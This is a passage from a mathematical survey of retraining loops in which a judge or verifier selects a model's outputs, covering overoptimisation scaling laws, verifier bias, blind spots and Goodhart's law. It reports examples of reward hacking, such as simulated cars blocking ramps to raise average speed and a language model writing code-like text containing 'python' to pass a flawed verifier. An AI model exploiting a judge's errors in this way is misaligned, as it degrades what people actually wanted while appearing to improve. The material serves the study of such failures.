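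$$\frac{K-1}{K}\left[(1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(e^{r_H})}{e^{\max r_H}} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t(e^{r_H}, e^{\tilde r})}{e^{\min \tilde r}}\right]$$

and the upper bound swaps the maximum and the minimum. The paper concludes that a positive covariance makes the loop robust to unfaithful picks, and that with a negative one the average may oscillate or move away from its maximum.

The denominators under the covariance are correct only when the covariance is negative. When it is positive, dividing it by the smallest possible value of $e^{\tilde r}$ gives the largest possible result, so the lower bound can exceed the true change. For example, suppose half the outputs score 0 and half score 1 on both scales, with $\phi = 1/2$ and unlimited candidates. The average of $e^{r_H}$ rises by 0.40, but the lemma's lower bound is 0.50. Swapping the two denominators corrects the bounds when the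 covariance is positive.

With few candidates, the bounds can fail even when $r_H$ has a negative covariance with $e^{r_J}$, because the covariance that matters is then the one between $r_H$ and the growth factor. The two covariances have opposite signs in generation 5 of the pairwise version of the four-kinds example. The covariance with $e^{r_J}$ is negative, and a round with unlimited candidates would lower human value by 0.06, but choosing between pairs raises it from 1.29 to 1.32.

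The main conclusion still holds with unlimited candidates, because the exact formula shows that a positive covariance guarantees a rise in the average for that round, though not for later ones. For example, if the four-kinds judge makes all the picks, the covariance with $e^{r_H}$ starts positive but turns negative in the fourth round. A negative covariance lowers the average only if the unfaithful picks outweigh the faithful ones.

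A loop can satisfy the paper's condition for robustness in a round that makes its outputs worse on average, because the condition uses the average of $e^{r_H}$ rather than average human value. Between generations 2 and 3 of the four-kinds example, the average of $e^{r_H}$ rises from 4.56 to 4.77 while average human value falls from 1.19 to 1.05. Exponentiation gives a lot of weight to additional excellent answers and very little to how bad the bad ones are.

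In some of the paper's CIFAR-10 runs, the researchers flipped the preference labels on a random 20% of image pairs in each round, trained a reward model on the result, and used that model for selection. The average true reward rose slightly and then fluctuated in one run, was still rising in the later rounds of a second, and gradually fell in a third. Random label errors evidently do more than add harmless noise to the judge, probably because a reward model fitted to a limited number of flipped labels generalises from them and overrates whole classes of images.

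### Many rounds as one large selection

Suppose now that the judge always keeps the highest-scoring of $K$ candidates, and that no two outputs tie. Let $F_t(s)$ be the probability that an output of generation $t$ scores at most $s$. The best of $K$ candidates scores at most $s$ only if all $K$ of them do, so

$$F_{t+1}(s) = F_t(s)^K, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad F_t(s) = F_0(s)^{K^t}$$

The right-hand side is also the distribution for the best of $K^t$ candidates from the first model. So with perfect learning, $t$ rounds of keeping the best of $K$ yield the same model as one round of keeping the best of $K^t$. For example, five rounds with $K = 4$ are equivalent to one round with $K = 1{,}024$.

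This makes it possible to say how far such a loop has moved. For the best of $n$ candidates, the KL divergence from the first model is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}024$. Each further round with $K = 4$ adds nearly $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats. A judge that picks by the softer rule of the earlier sections usually moves the model less. Since no growth factor exceeds $K$, the divergence after $t$ rounds is at most $t \log K$ for any way of choosing one candidate out of $K$.

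In the four-kinds example, with strict selection of the best of four, the average human value after rounds one to five is 1.25, 1.40, 0.58, −0.77 and −1.00. The second figure matches the earlier test with 16 candidates, which in effect covered only the first two rounds of this loop. Answers of the same kind tie, but the equivalence still holds if the judge breaks ties at random.

The equivalence also makes a large body of research on best-of-$n$ sampling relevant to loops.

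### Measured curves of overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the value of answers to humans changes as selection gets stronger. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used the smaller judges to select answers or train models, and scored the results with the gold model.

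The gold score first rose and then fell while the judge's own score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the first model, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here RL stands for reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the judge and differ between the two formulas. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. A loop that keeps the best of four outputs each round goes beyond that range in its eighth round.

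Only the best-of-$n$ curve applies to such a loop. Reinforcement learning required far more divergence for the same gain in judge score, and Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by their divergence. They found the two methods more alike when they plotted the gold score against the judge score.

They interpret the constants using Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Part of the gap between $\alpha$ and the slope of the judge's own score reflects noise, which makes real progress slower than it appears. They show that if independent, normally distributed noise were the only fault, the gold score would keep rising with the judge score, consistent with the result for independent errors above. They attribute the decline, and hence most of $\beta$, to answers unlike those the judge was trained on. For example, if longer answers won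 in the training data, the judge may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

Larger judges had smaller values of $\beta$ and better peaks. The size of the model under selection mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. This suggests that the judge determines how much selection is safe, at least for these two sizes.

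Later work has confirmed the rise and fall but has not settled the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train on preference comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the standard. That curve had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence itself, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ curve, fitted about as well.

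Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data behind the judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, human values are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the judge learns from $M$ comparisons. No policy within a divergence $D$ of the first model can then gain more than

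$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are candidate answers to a typical prompt. Extra selection stops paying once $D$ reaches roughly $\log(pM)$. Beyond that point more data would help, but slowly, since doubling the ceiling takes roughly the fourth power of $pM$.

The experiments on the dependence on $M$ used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, judges of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured each judge's peak, the best gold score over all values of $n$ up to 8,192. With the smallest judge, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, against 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ did almost as well for that judge (99.0%). For the two larger judges, the advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ was small but statistically significant when the labels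 were clean. So the peak certainly grows very slowly with data, but the square-root form is less well established.

For a loop that keeps the best of $K$, the divergence is about $t\log K$, so the rule amounts to stopping when $K^t$ is near $pM$. With $K = 4$ and 300,000 comparisons, the rule allows at most nine rounds, and fewer if $p$ is well below 1. Following it does not guarantee safety, because the scores in Aouad and colleagues' theory are the best estimates the data allow, and with such scores too much selection leads to a plateau, never a decline. A judge with a blind spot can become harmful much earlier, as the four-kinds judge does after two rounds.

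These curves come from experiments in which another model stood in for people. Gao and colleagues point out that their design misses any gap between the labels and what people intend. The researchers also selected outputs or trained only once, from a fixed starting model, so the results apply to a loop only as far as each retraining step reproduces the selected outputs.

### Image models over several rounds

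Ferbach and colleagues retrained a model repeatedly in two CIFAR-10 runs, one selecting for airplanes and the other for the classifier's confidence. In both runs, only the first model was trained on real pictures.

The covariance law explains why the mix of classes changed in the confidence run, although its score names no class. Give an image the value 1 if it belongs to a certain class and 0 if it doesn't. The average of that value is the class's share of the output, and with many candidates the law multiplies this share in each round by

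$$\frac{\text{average of } e^{r_J} \text{ within the class}}{\text{average of } e^{r_J} \text{ over all images}}$$

The shares can stay constant only if this average is the same for every class. The judge score in this run was 15 times the classifier's confidence, so two images with confidences of 0.99 and 0.95 differ by 0.6 points. With many candidates, that gap multiplies the odds of the first image relative to the second by 1.8 in a single round. Small differences in how easily the classifier recognises horses and cats are therefore enough to upset the balance between them within a few rounds.

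Three independent runs produced nearly the same curves. Random sampling should have favored different classes in different runs, so the imbalance more likely comes from a stable property of the classifier, the first model, or both.

Ferbach and colleagues also tracked standard measures of image quality. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, got much worse in both runs. They attribute this mostly to the uneven classes, because in the airplane run the distance levelled off at the same time as the share of airplanes. Precision, which estimates how many of the generated images look realistic, went up in both runs, and most in the confidence run. A developer who checked only whether that run's images looked real would have seen steady improvement while the mix of classes grew more lopsided.

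## When the judge only accepts or rejects

The judges in the earlier sections compare outputs with one another. Many training pipelines use a simpler judge, usually called a verifier, which accepts or rejects each output on its own. For example, a program can run unit tests on generated code, and a classifier can discard images that look fake.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse a loop in which a verifier filters the data and the model estimates a quantity with a true value. People want the estimate to be correct, so drift here is the estimate's distance from that value.

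### A verifier with a centre

The setting is linear regression. Each data point pairs an input $x$, a list of $p$ numbers, with a response $y = x^\top\theta^\star + \xi$. Here $\theta^\star$ is the true list of $p$ coefficients, and $\xi$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Least squares on $n_0$ real points gives the first estimate. In each round, the model generates responses from its current estimate plus fresh noise, the verifier accepts some of the points, and least squares on the accepted points alone gives the next estimate.

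The verifier has its own approximate version of the coefficients, the centre $\theta_c$, and the truth lies within a radius $r$ of it. It accepts a point if

$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\,\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

where $\|x\|$ is the length of $x$ and $\sigma_c$ is an allowance for noise. A point passes if its response is close enough to the verifier's own prediction, whether above or below it. The verifier's bias is $\Delta = \|\theta^\star - \theta_c\|$, the distance from its centre to the truth. The radius sets its selectivity, since a smaller $r$ lets fewer points through. Nobody needs to know $\theta_c$ or $r$. A human verifier might be unable to state either and still give consistent answers.

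Yi and colleagues choose the generated inputs along $p$ perpendicular unit vectors, which splits the problem into $p$ separate one-dimensional problems. In each, the verifier accepts values within $r + \sigma_c$ of its own centre.

### The effect of one round

The generated values scatter evenly around the current estimate. If that estimate is below the verifier's centre, the verifier rejects more of the low values than the high ones, so the average of the accepted values is closer to the centre than the estimate was. An estimate above the centre moves down for the same reason.

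This pull reduces variance, because first estimates from different real samples end up closer together. It also adds bias if the centre is wrong. Theorem 3.1 puts the two effects into one formula for the average squared error after a round:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta^1-\theta^\star\|^2 \approx \sum_{j=1}^p\left(\frac{m_{2,j}}{n_1} + m_{1,j}^2 + \frac{m_{2,j}^2 + m_{1,j}m_{3,j}}{\mu_j^2}\right)$$

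Here $n_1$ is the number of accepted points per direction, and $\mu_j^2$ measures how much information the real data contain about direction $j$. The constants $m_{1,j}$, $m_{2,j}$ and $m_{3,j}$ are the mean, variance and third central moment of the noise in the points the verifier would accept if the estimate were exactly right.

The first term comes from the randomness of the generated sample, and generating more data makes it negligible. The second is the added bias, which is zero when the verifier's centre is correct. The third is mostly what remains of the first estimate's error, which contributed $1/\mu_j^2$ before the round. Since $m_{2,j}$ is always below 1, an unbiased verifier always helps when there is enough generated data.

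### Many rounds

Theorem 4.1 covers repeated rounds. Write $D_k$ for the average squared distance between the estimate after $k$ rounds and the verifier's centre, and $n_k$ for the number of accepted points per direction in the next round. The theorem follows from a bound on each single round, which holds for some constant $\rho$ below 1:

$$D_{k+1} \le \rho^2 D_k + \frac{\rho\,p\,\sigma^2}{n_k}$$

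The second term is sampling noise and vanishes if the number of accepted points grows without limit. The estimate's distance to the verifier's centre then shrinks by at least the factor $\rho$ in every round, so the estimate converges to $\theta_c$, which is a distance $\Delta$ from the truth.

The verifier's selectivity affects only $\rho$, and therefore how fast the estimate approaches the verifier's centre. With unit noise, a verifier that accepts values within 2 of its centre has $\rho = 0.77$. Once the estimate is near the centre, this verifier rejects only about 5% of points, but it still halves the remaining distance in fewer than three rounds. Widening the range to 3 gives $\rho = 0.97$, and halving the distance then takes about 26 rounds. Without a verifier, nothing pulls the estimate toward the centre, and it wanders at random from where it started.

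Whether the loop is worth running depends on how good the first estimate was. With 8 dimensions, unit noise and 100 well-spread real points, the first estimate has an average squared error of about 8/100, or 0.08. In the long run the loop brings the squared error to $\Delta^2$, so it helps only if $\Delta$ is below about 0.28. With 1,000 real points the threshold drops to 0.09, because the first estimate has less error.

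For the verifier with $\rho = 0.77$ and unlimited generated data, the squared error after $k$ rounds is roughly $0.08\rho^{2k} + \Delta^2(1-\rho^k)^2$.

| Bias $\Delta$ | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.017 | 0.006 | <0.001 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.061 | 0.089 | 0.137 | 0.213 | 0.250 |
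| 1 | 0.080 | 0.099 | 0.305 | 0.528 | 0.853 | 1 |

Yi and colleagues distinguish three cases. An unbiased verifier keeps improving the estimate until it reaches the truth. A mildly biased one helps at first, but then the gains level off or reverse. A strongly biased one makes the estimate worse. They consider the mildly biased case the most relevant in practice, but its outcomes vary widely. With a bias of $\Delta = 0.2$, the loop loses part of its early gain but still halves the original error, while with $\Delta = 0.5$ it ends with three times the original error. For this verifier, a single round helps whenever $\Delta$ is below about 0.79. A developer who tested only the first round would approve every verifier with a bias between 0.28 and 0.79, all of which do harm in the end.

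Under the model's assumption that the truth lies within $r$ of the centre, the final error cannot exceed $r$. The proof of convergence doesn't use that assumption, so if the truth lies farther away, the estimate still moves to the centre, but $r$ no longer limits the error.

### What the experiments test

Yi and colleagues first simulated the regression, the only one of their experiments in which the bias is a known number. Over 60 rounds with $\Delta = 1$, while the sample grew from 100 to 5,500 points, the estimate converged to the verifier's centre rather than the truth, and a smaller radius made it converge faster. With $\Delta = 0$, filtered retraining consistently beat unfiltered retraining. The estimate also moved to the centre when the inputs were random and when the verifier's region was an ellipsoid or a polyhedron.

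The second experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The first model, a variational autoencoder (a small image generator), learned from 500 real images. The verifier was a classifier trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and each round kept the 10% of generated images per digit that the verifier rated most likely to be real. After 40 rounds, the best model reached a Fréchet inception distance of 21.17, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a model trained on 60,000 real images. When the verifier was trained on fewer real images, image quality stopped improving early or declined. When the first model had learned from all 60,000 images, filtering no longer improved the distance but still prevented the severe collapse seen without it.

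This verifier was certainly imperfect, although nobody can measure its $\Delta$. A second metric, the negative evidence lower bound, estimates how poorly a model accounts for held-out digits. In separate runs of 50 rounds, it improved until somewhere between rounds 10 and 15, then worsened to about 111, compared with 92.12 for the model trained on all the real images. The Fréchet distance kept improving throughout. Yi and colleagues attribute the worsening to a verifier that favours realistic-looking digits and rejects too many of the harder ones. Keeping the top 10% is also closer to ranking than to the theory's fixed acceptance range, so the worsening would fit the account of preference selection equally well.

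In the third experiment, SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, summarised news articles from the XSUM dataset. In each of 15 retraining rounds, a verifier kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with the human-written references. Scores on test articles rose and then levelled off, while retraining without filtering brought no real gain. The verifier compared summaries with the true references, using the same measure as the final test, so the experiment shows that retraining can benefit from a good verifier, but it cannot show drift towards a biased one.

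### Why the drift has a limit here

Under preference selection, the loop converges to the judge's top set, and a rare output that the judge badly overrates can determine the outcome. In the regression model, drift stops at $\Delta$. This difference comes from the assumption that the verifier rejects values too far above or below a centre near the truth.

Yi and colleagues prove this for a model that estimates a single number. If the verifier accepts only values between $a$ and $b$, the estimate converges to the midpoint. If it accepts everything above $a$, the estimate grows without bound, and it grows faster if the threshold rises during training. Suppose the estimate starts at 0 with unit noise. If the verifier accepts everything above 0, the estimate reaches about 2.1 after ten rounds, in ever smaller steps. If a judge instead keeps the highest tenth of values in each round, the threshold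 rises with the estimate, which reaches 17.5.

The yes-or-no format alone does not provide such a limit. Suppose the model can represent any distribution, and let $a(x)$ be the probability that the verifier accepts output $x$. Retraining on accepted outputs multiplies each output's probability by $a(x)$ and rescales. This is the same update as preference selection with unlimited candidates, with $a(x)$ in place of $e^{r_J(x)}$. Repeated retraining therefore converges to the outputs the verifier is most likely to accept, regardless of how much humans value them.

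In the four-kinds example, a verifier that accepts every answer with a judge score of at least 2 passes the excellent answers and the judge-pleasing but wrong ones. One round then produces the same mix as a tie for the top score, with an average human value of 1.73, and later rounds change nothing. If the threshold rises to 2.1, only the wrong answers pass, and human value is −1. A stricter verifier therefore changes the final result in this example, while in the regression model it changes only how quickly training reaches that result.

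*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems. When a verifier wrongly accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, training stalled below its potential. An asymmetric version of this error could make performance collapse, even though the verifier's error rate was lower.

The limit also requires a single correct answer that the verifier can be centred near. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may not have a single true model.

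### Random errors and blind spots

Other theories describe a verifier by its error rates instead of a centre. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, study one round in which a classifier learns from generated labels, a fraction $p$ of them wrong. The verifier keeps a correct label with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. With unlimited data, the trained classifier is perfectly accurate if

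$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and always wrong if $p$ is larger. The threshold is the point at which wrong labels start to outnumber correct ones among those kept. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones has $p_\star = 0.75$, so it can rescue a generator that is wrong most of the time. The abrupt switch depends on unlimited data. El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data*, found a smooth transition when they analysed a mix of real and filtered data in high dimensions.

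Feng and colleagues also tested verifiers on news summaries written by Llama-2. A fine-tuned Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but selecting with it worked about as well as selecting at random. Selecting with Llama-2 itself worked better, and the measured $p_\star$ predicted this order. How well a model produces outputs is evidently a poor guide to how well it selects them.

A generative loop can recover where Feng's classifier fails, because it reproduces the proportions of the accepted data instead of learning the majority label. With the same verifier, each round cuts the odds of a wrong answer to a third of what they were. A model that starts by giving wrong answers 80% of the time gives them 57% of the time after one round and 13% after three. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, prove a similar result for reinforcement learning with yes-or-no rewards. As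 long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, random errors slow learning but don't change its final result.

Experiments support this up to a point. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a language model on programming problems. For each group of answers, there was a fixed probability that they would reverse every test result. At a 20% reversal rate, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training without errors, although the confidence interval allows a loss of 2.9 points. They drew new errors each time, so no particular wrong answer could consistently benefit. In a single run that used a small language model as the verifier instead, the best score was 0.704, compared with 0.900 for correct tests.

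A blind spot works differently, because the verifier accepts the same wrong answer every time. If correct answers pass 90% of the time and one kind of wrong answer always passes, the ratio of that wrong kind to correct answers grows by about 11% each round. If the wrong kind starts out one tenth as common, it becomes as common as correct answers after 22 rounds. Egashira and colleagues deliberately made their verifier accept any answer that contained the word "python", and the model learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary result. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. They conclude that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate.

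If the check never errs, a model can reach high accuracy even when most of the answers it gets from an outside source are wrong. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) let the model try each prompt $k$ times and keep a correct answer if there is one. An outside source, such as a human annotator, answers the remaining prompts, and only a fraction $\beta$ of its answers need to be correct. Those answers enter the training data unfiltered but with a small fixed total weight, so the correct answers accumulated over the rounds outweigh the wrong ones. If $\beta$ is 10%, Theorem 6 guarantees 95% accuracy after 58 rounds, for a suitable weight and a large enough $k$. Unlike the curated loop, this procedure can add answers that the first model would never have produced. The guarantee doesn't cover checks that can err, which Amin and colleagues leave to future work.

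## What theory can and cannot bound

A verifier centred near the truth limits how far a model can drift. A judge that ranks outputs has no such centre, so any limit on the damage must come from an assumption about the judge's error. Assuming a maximum error gives a limit that holds for any number of training rounds, but nobody can check that assumption. A labelled sample is enough to estimate the average error, or the correlation between judge and humans, but limits based on these estimates loosen as training continues.

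### The largest error

Write $e$ for judge error. Let $b$ be an output with the highest human value and $x$ any output in the top set $A$. The judge scores $x$ at least as high as $b$, so $r_H(x) + e(x) \ge r_H(b) + e(b)$, and therefore

$$r_H(b) - r_H(x) \;\le\; e(x) - e(b) \;\le\; \max e - \min e$$

At the fixed point, drift against the best available output can't exceed the gap between the judge's largest and smallest errors. In the four-kinds example, the judge overrates judge-pleasing answers by 3.5 and makes no other errors, so the limit is 3.5. The actual drift is 3, which is 0.5 below the limit because the judge scores these answers 0.5 higher than excellent ones.

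A similar limit holds before the loop settles. With unlimited candidates, the model after $t$ rounds maximises the average judge score minus $D(p\,\|\,p_0)/t$, as in RLHF. By that measure it must do at least as well as the first model cut down to the best outputs $B$, whose divergence is $\log(1/P_0(B))$. Drift after $t$ rounds is therefore at most

$$\max e - \min e + \frac{\log(1/P_0(B))}{t}$$

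After ten rounds of the example this gives 3.73, against an actual drift of 2.81.

$\max e$ is hard to know because it is the largest error over everything the first model can produce. A sample can give a lower bound on it but not an upper bound. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note that some work on robust reinforcement learning assumes a fixed cap on the error. They reject this assumption because, in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy and the true reward differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.

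### The average error

The final model is the first model cut down to $A$ and rescaled, so its average error is at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_*}|e| = \frac{1}{P_0(A)}\sum_{x\in A}p_0(x)\,|e(x)| \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}|e|}{P_0(A)}$$

The loop can magnify the judge's average error by at most one over the starting probability of the top set, a factor of 100 in the example. The example reaches this limit, with the average error growing from 0.035 to 3.5, because all of the error lies in the top set.

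Early rounds can't magnify it that much. No growth factor exceeds $K$, and outputs in the top set have the largest growth factor in every round, so

$$\frac{p_t(x)}{p_0(x)} \le \min\left\{K^t,\ \frac{1}{P_0(A)}\right\}$$

and the average error grows by at most the same factor. When the judge chooses between pairs, three rounds can multiply the error by at most eight, from 0.035 to 0.28. In the example it reaches 0.14. For long texts, the top set may be a single answer with a starting probability far below one in a billion. The second limit is then useless, and only the number of rounds offers any protection.

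### Correlation with human value

Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that the judge's scores correlate with human value over the outputs of the first model. They measure how far a later model $p$ has moved by the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\right] - 1$$

An output that has become a thousand times more common adds a thousand times its share to this average, but only about seven times its share to the KL divergence. At the fixed point of the loop, $\chi^2$ is $1/P_0(A) - 1$, or 99 in the example.

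The proof takes a few lines. Standardise both scores so that $z_J$ and $z_H$ have mean 0 and variance 1 over the first model's outputs, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. The combination $z_J - \rho z_H$ then has mean 0 and variance $1-\rho^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from $p_0$ to $p$ can't raise its average by more than $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_p[r_H]-\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[r_H]}{\sigma_H} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_p[r_J]-\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[r_J]}{\sigma_J} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

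where $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_J$ are the standard deviations of the two scores under the first model. Human value is sure to have risen if the judge's gain, in standard deviations, exceeds the square-root term.

In the four-kinds example, $\rho$ is 0.84 and both standard deviations are about 0.62. With unlimited candidates, the guarantee develops as follows.

| Generation | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed human value | Actual human value |
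|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 17.9 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 44.2 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Limit | 99 | −1.17 | −1.00 |

The guarantee and the actual human value peak in the same generation, and both fall below the starting value of 0.79 in the same round. The guarantee is this accurate because the example has a single error, on the outputs that the loop amplifies, which is nearly the worst case that the inequality allows. In other cases, the guarantee can be far too low. For the judge that ranked the lower three kinds in reverse order, $\rho$ is 0.17 and the guaranteed final value is −0.58, although that loop ends with only excellent answers, worth 2.

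A developer could in principle use this guarantee to decide when to stop. They can measure the judge's gain without human labels and estimate $\rho$ and $\sigma_H$ from a labelled sample of the first model's answers. But the sample can miss rare judge-pleasing answers. If one answer in 100 is judge-pleasing, a sample of 200 will include none of them 13% of the time. The estimated correlation is then 1, and the formula counts the judge's whole gain as real.

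A much higher correlation may improve the final guarantee only slightly. If the judge-pleasing kind starts at one answer in 10,000, the correlation rises to 0.998, but $\chi^2$ at the fixed point also rises, to 9,999. The guaranteed final value therefore moves from −1.17 to −1.00. There would also be a 98% chance that the 200 labelled answers include none of the judge-pleasing kind and so don't reveal the problem.

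Laidlaw and colleagues checked their assumption in five simulated tasks. In one, a program controls a few self-driving cars to improve traffic flow, and average speed serves as the proxy for short journeys. Higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys when the cars behave like human drivers. But when the researchers trained the program to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the motorway ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved faster while the cars on the ramps stood still. In all five tasks, the proxy correlated with the true reward at first, and training on it lowered the true reward.

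Their theory suggests penalising $\chi^2$ instead of the KL divergence. In the language-model task, a gold reward model gave the starting model a score of 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered that to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best $\chi^2$ penalty 16.94. These are medians over five runs, and the difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between the KL runs.

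### Normally distributed scores

More exact results are possible if we know the shape of the error distribution. Suppose human value and judge error are jointly normal over the first model's outputs, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. Multiplying a joint normal distribution by $e^{t\,r_J}$ shifts its averages and leaves its variances unchanged. After $t$ rounds with unlimited candidates, human value has risen by $t(a+c)$ and the judge score by $t(a+b+2c)$, so a constant fraction of the judge's gain is real:

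$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) derive the same fraction for selection that keeps only outputs above a rising threshold (*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*). If $a = 4$, $b = 1$ and the error is independent of human value, four fifths of the gain is in human value.

They require human value to vary more than the error ($a > b$). This keeps the formula's numerator positive, because a covariance can't be more negative than $-\sqrt{ab}$. Without that condition, the numerator can be negative. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, for example, human value falls by a quarter of a point for every point the judge score gains, starting in the first round. Since the fraction never changes, human value in this model either rises or falls forever, so the model can't produce the rise and later fall that Gao and colleagues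 measured.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show that when judge error is independent of human value, drift from what humans wanted depends strongly on whether that error is heavy-tailed.

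Suppose a judge's score is human value plus an error, and selection keeps every output that scores above $m$. An output of human value $g$ is kept only if its error exceeds $m - g$, so worse outputs need larger errors. If human value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential with rate $\lambda$, an output's chance of being kept is proportional to $e^{\lambda g}$ once $m$ is above 1. Raising $m$ further doesn't change the relative advantage of better outputs, so the average human value of the kept outputs stays at about $1 - 1/\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is large. For example, it is about 0.9 when the errors average 0.1.

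With power-law errors, the advantage disappears as $m$ grows. If the chance of an error above $x$ is proportional to $x^{-2.5}$, an output of value 1 is 30% more likely to get through than one of value 0 when $m$ is 10, but only 2.5% more likely when $m$ is 100. The mix of human values among the selected outputs therefore approaches that of the first model's outputs. Human value first rises and then returns to where it started, so all of the judge's remaining gain is error.

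On the way there, judge score and human value become negatively correlated among the selected outputs. If the errors have a density proportional to $x^{-\beta}$, those above a high threshold exceed it by an average of $1/(\beta-2)$ times the threshold. Worse outputs need a larger error to be selected, so those selected exceed their threshold by more and score higher on average. With exponential errors, the average excess is the same at any threshold, so the correlation is zero.

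In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that human value also returns to its starting average when it is unbounded, provided that its tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if both have power-law tails, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. The highest-scoring outputs are the ones people value most if human value has the heavier tail. If the error does, the correlation between score and human value turns negative, though possibly only after extreme selection. In one of their cases this happens at about the best one in four million outputs, a level of selection that a loop keeping the best of four reaches in its eleventh round.

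El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rule of thumb. If judge and humans correlate at $\rho$, selecting a smaller fraction of outputs than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive. They put the limit at about half of all outputs for a correlation of 0.9, and at 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These percentages are rough because the rule drops constant factors and the calculation behind it gives human value a variance of 1, although values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12.

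These results are consistent with the earlier finding that independent errors never lower human value, because that finding relied on the weight $e^{t\,r_J}$ splitting into one factor for value and one for error. If the error is heavy-tailed, the average of $e^{r_J}$ is infinite, so a round with unlimited candidates has no well-defined outcome. A round with finitely many candidates has a well-defined outcome, but its growth factors don't split this way.

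### Why a small KL divergence is no protection

Developers who use RLHF penalise KL divergence partly to keep the model close to outputs that the reward model can judge. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed. In that case, for any target score and any positive divergence, however small, some model reaches that score without exceeding that divergence.

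Their construction makes very high scores slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a judge score above $s$ is $s^{-3}$ under the first model. Scores above a million then have a probability of $10^{-18}$. Raise that to one in 100,000 and leave the proportions among the other outputs alone. The average score rises by 15, because the outputs above a million average 1.5 million. The divergence is about

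$$10^{-5}\,\log\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-18}} \approx 0.0003 \text{ nats}$$

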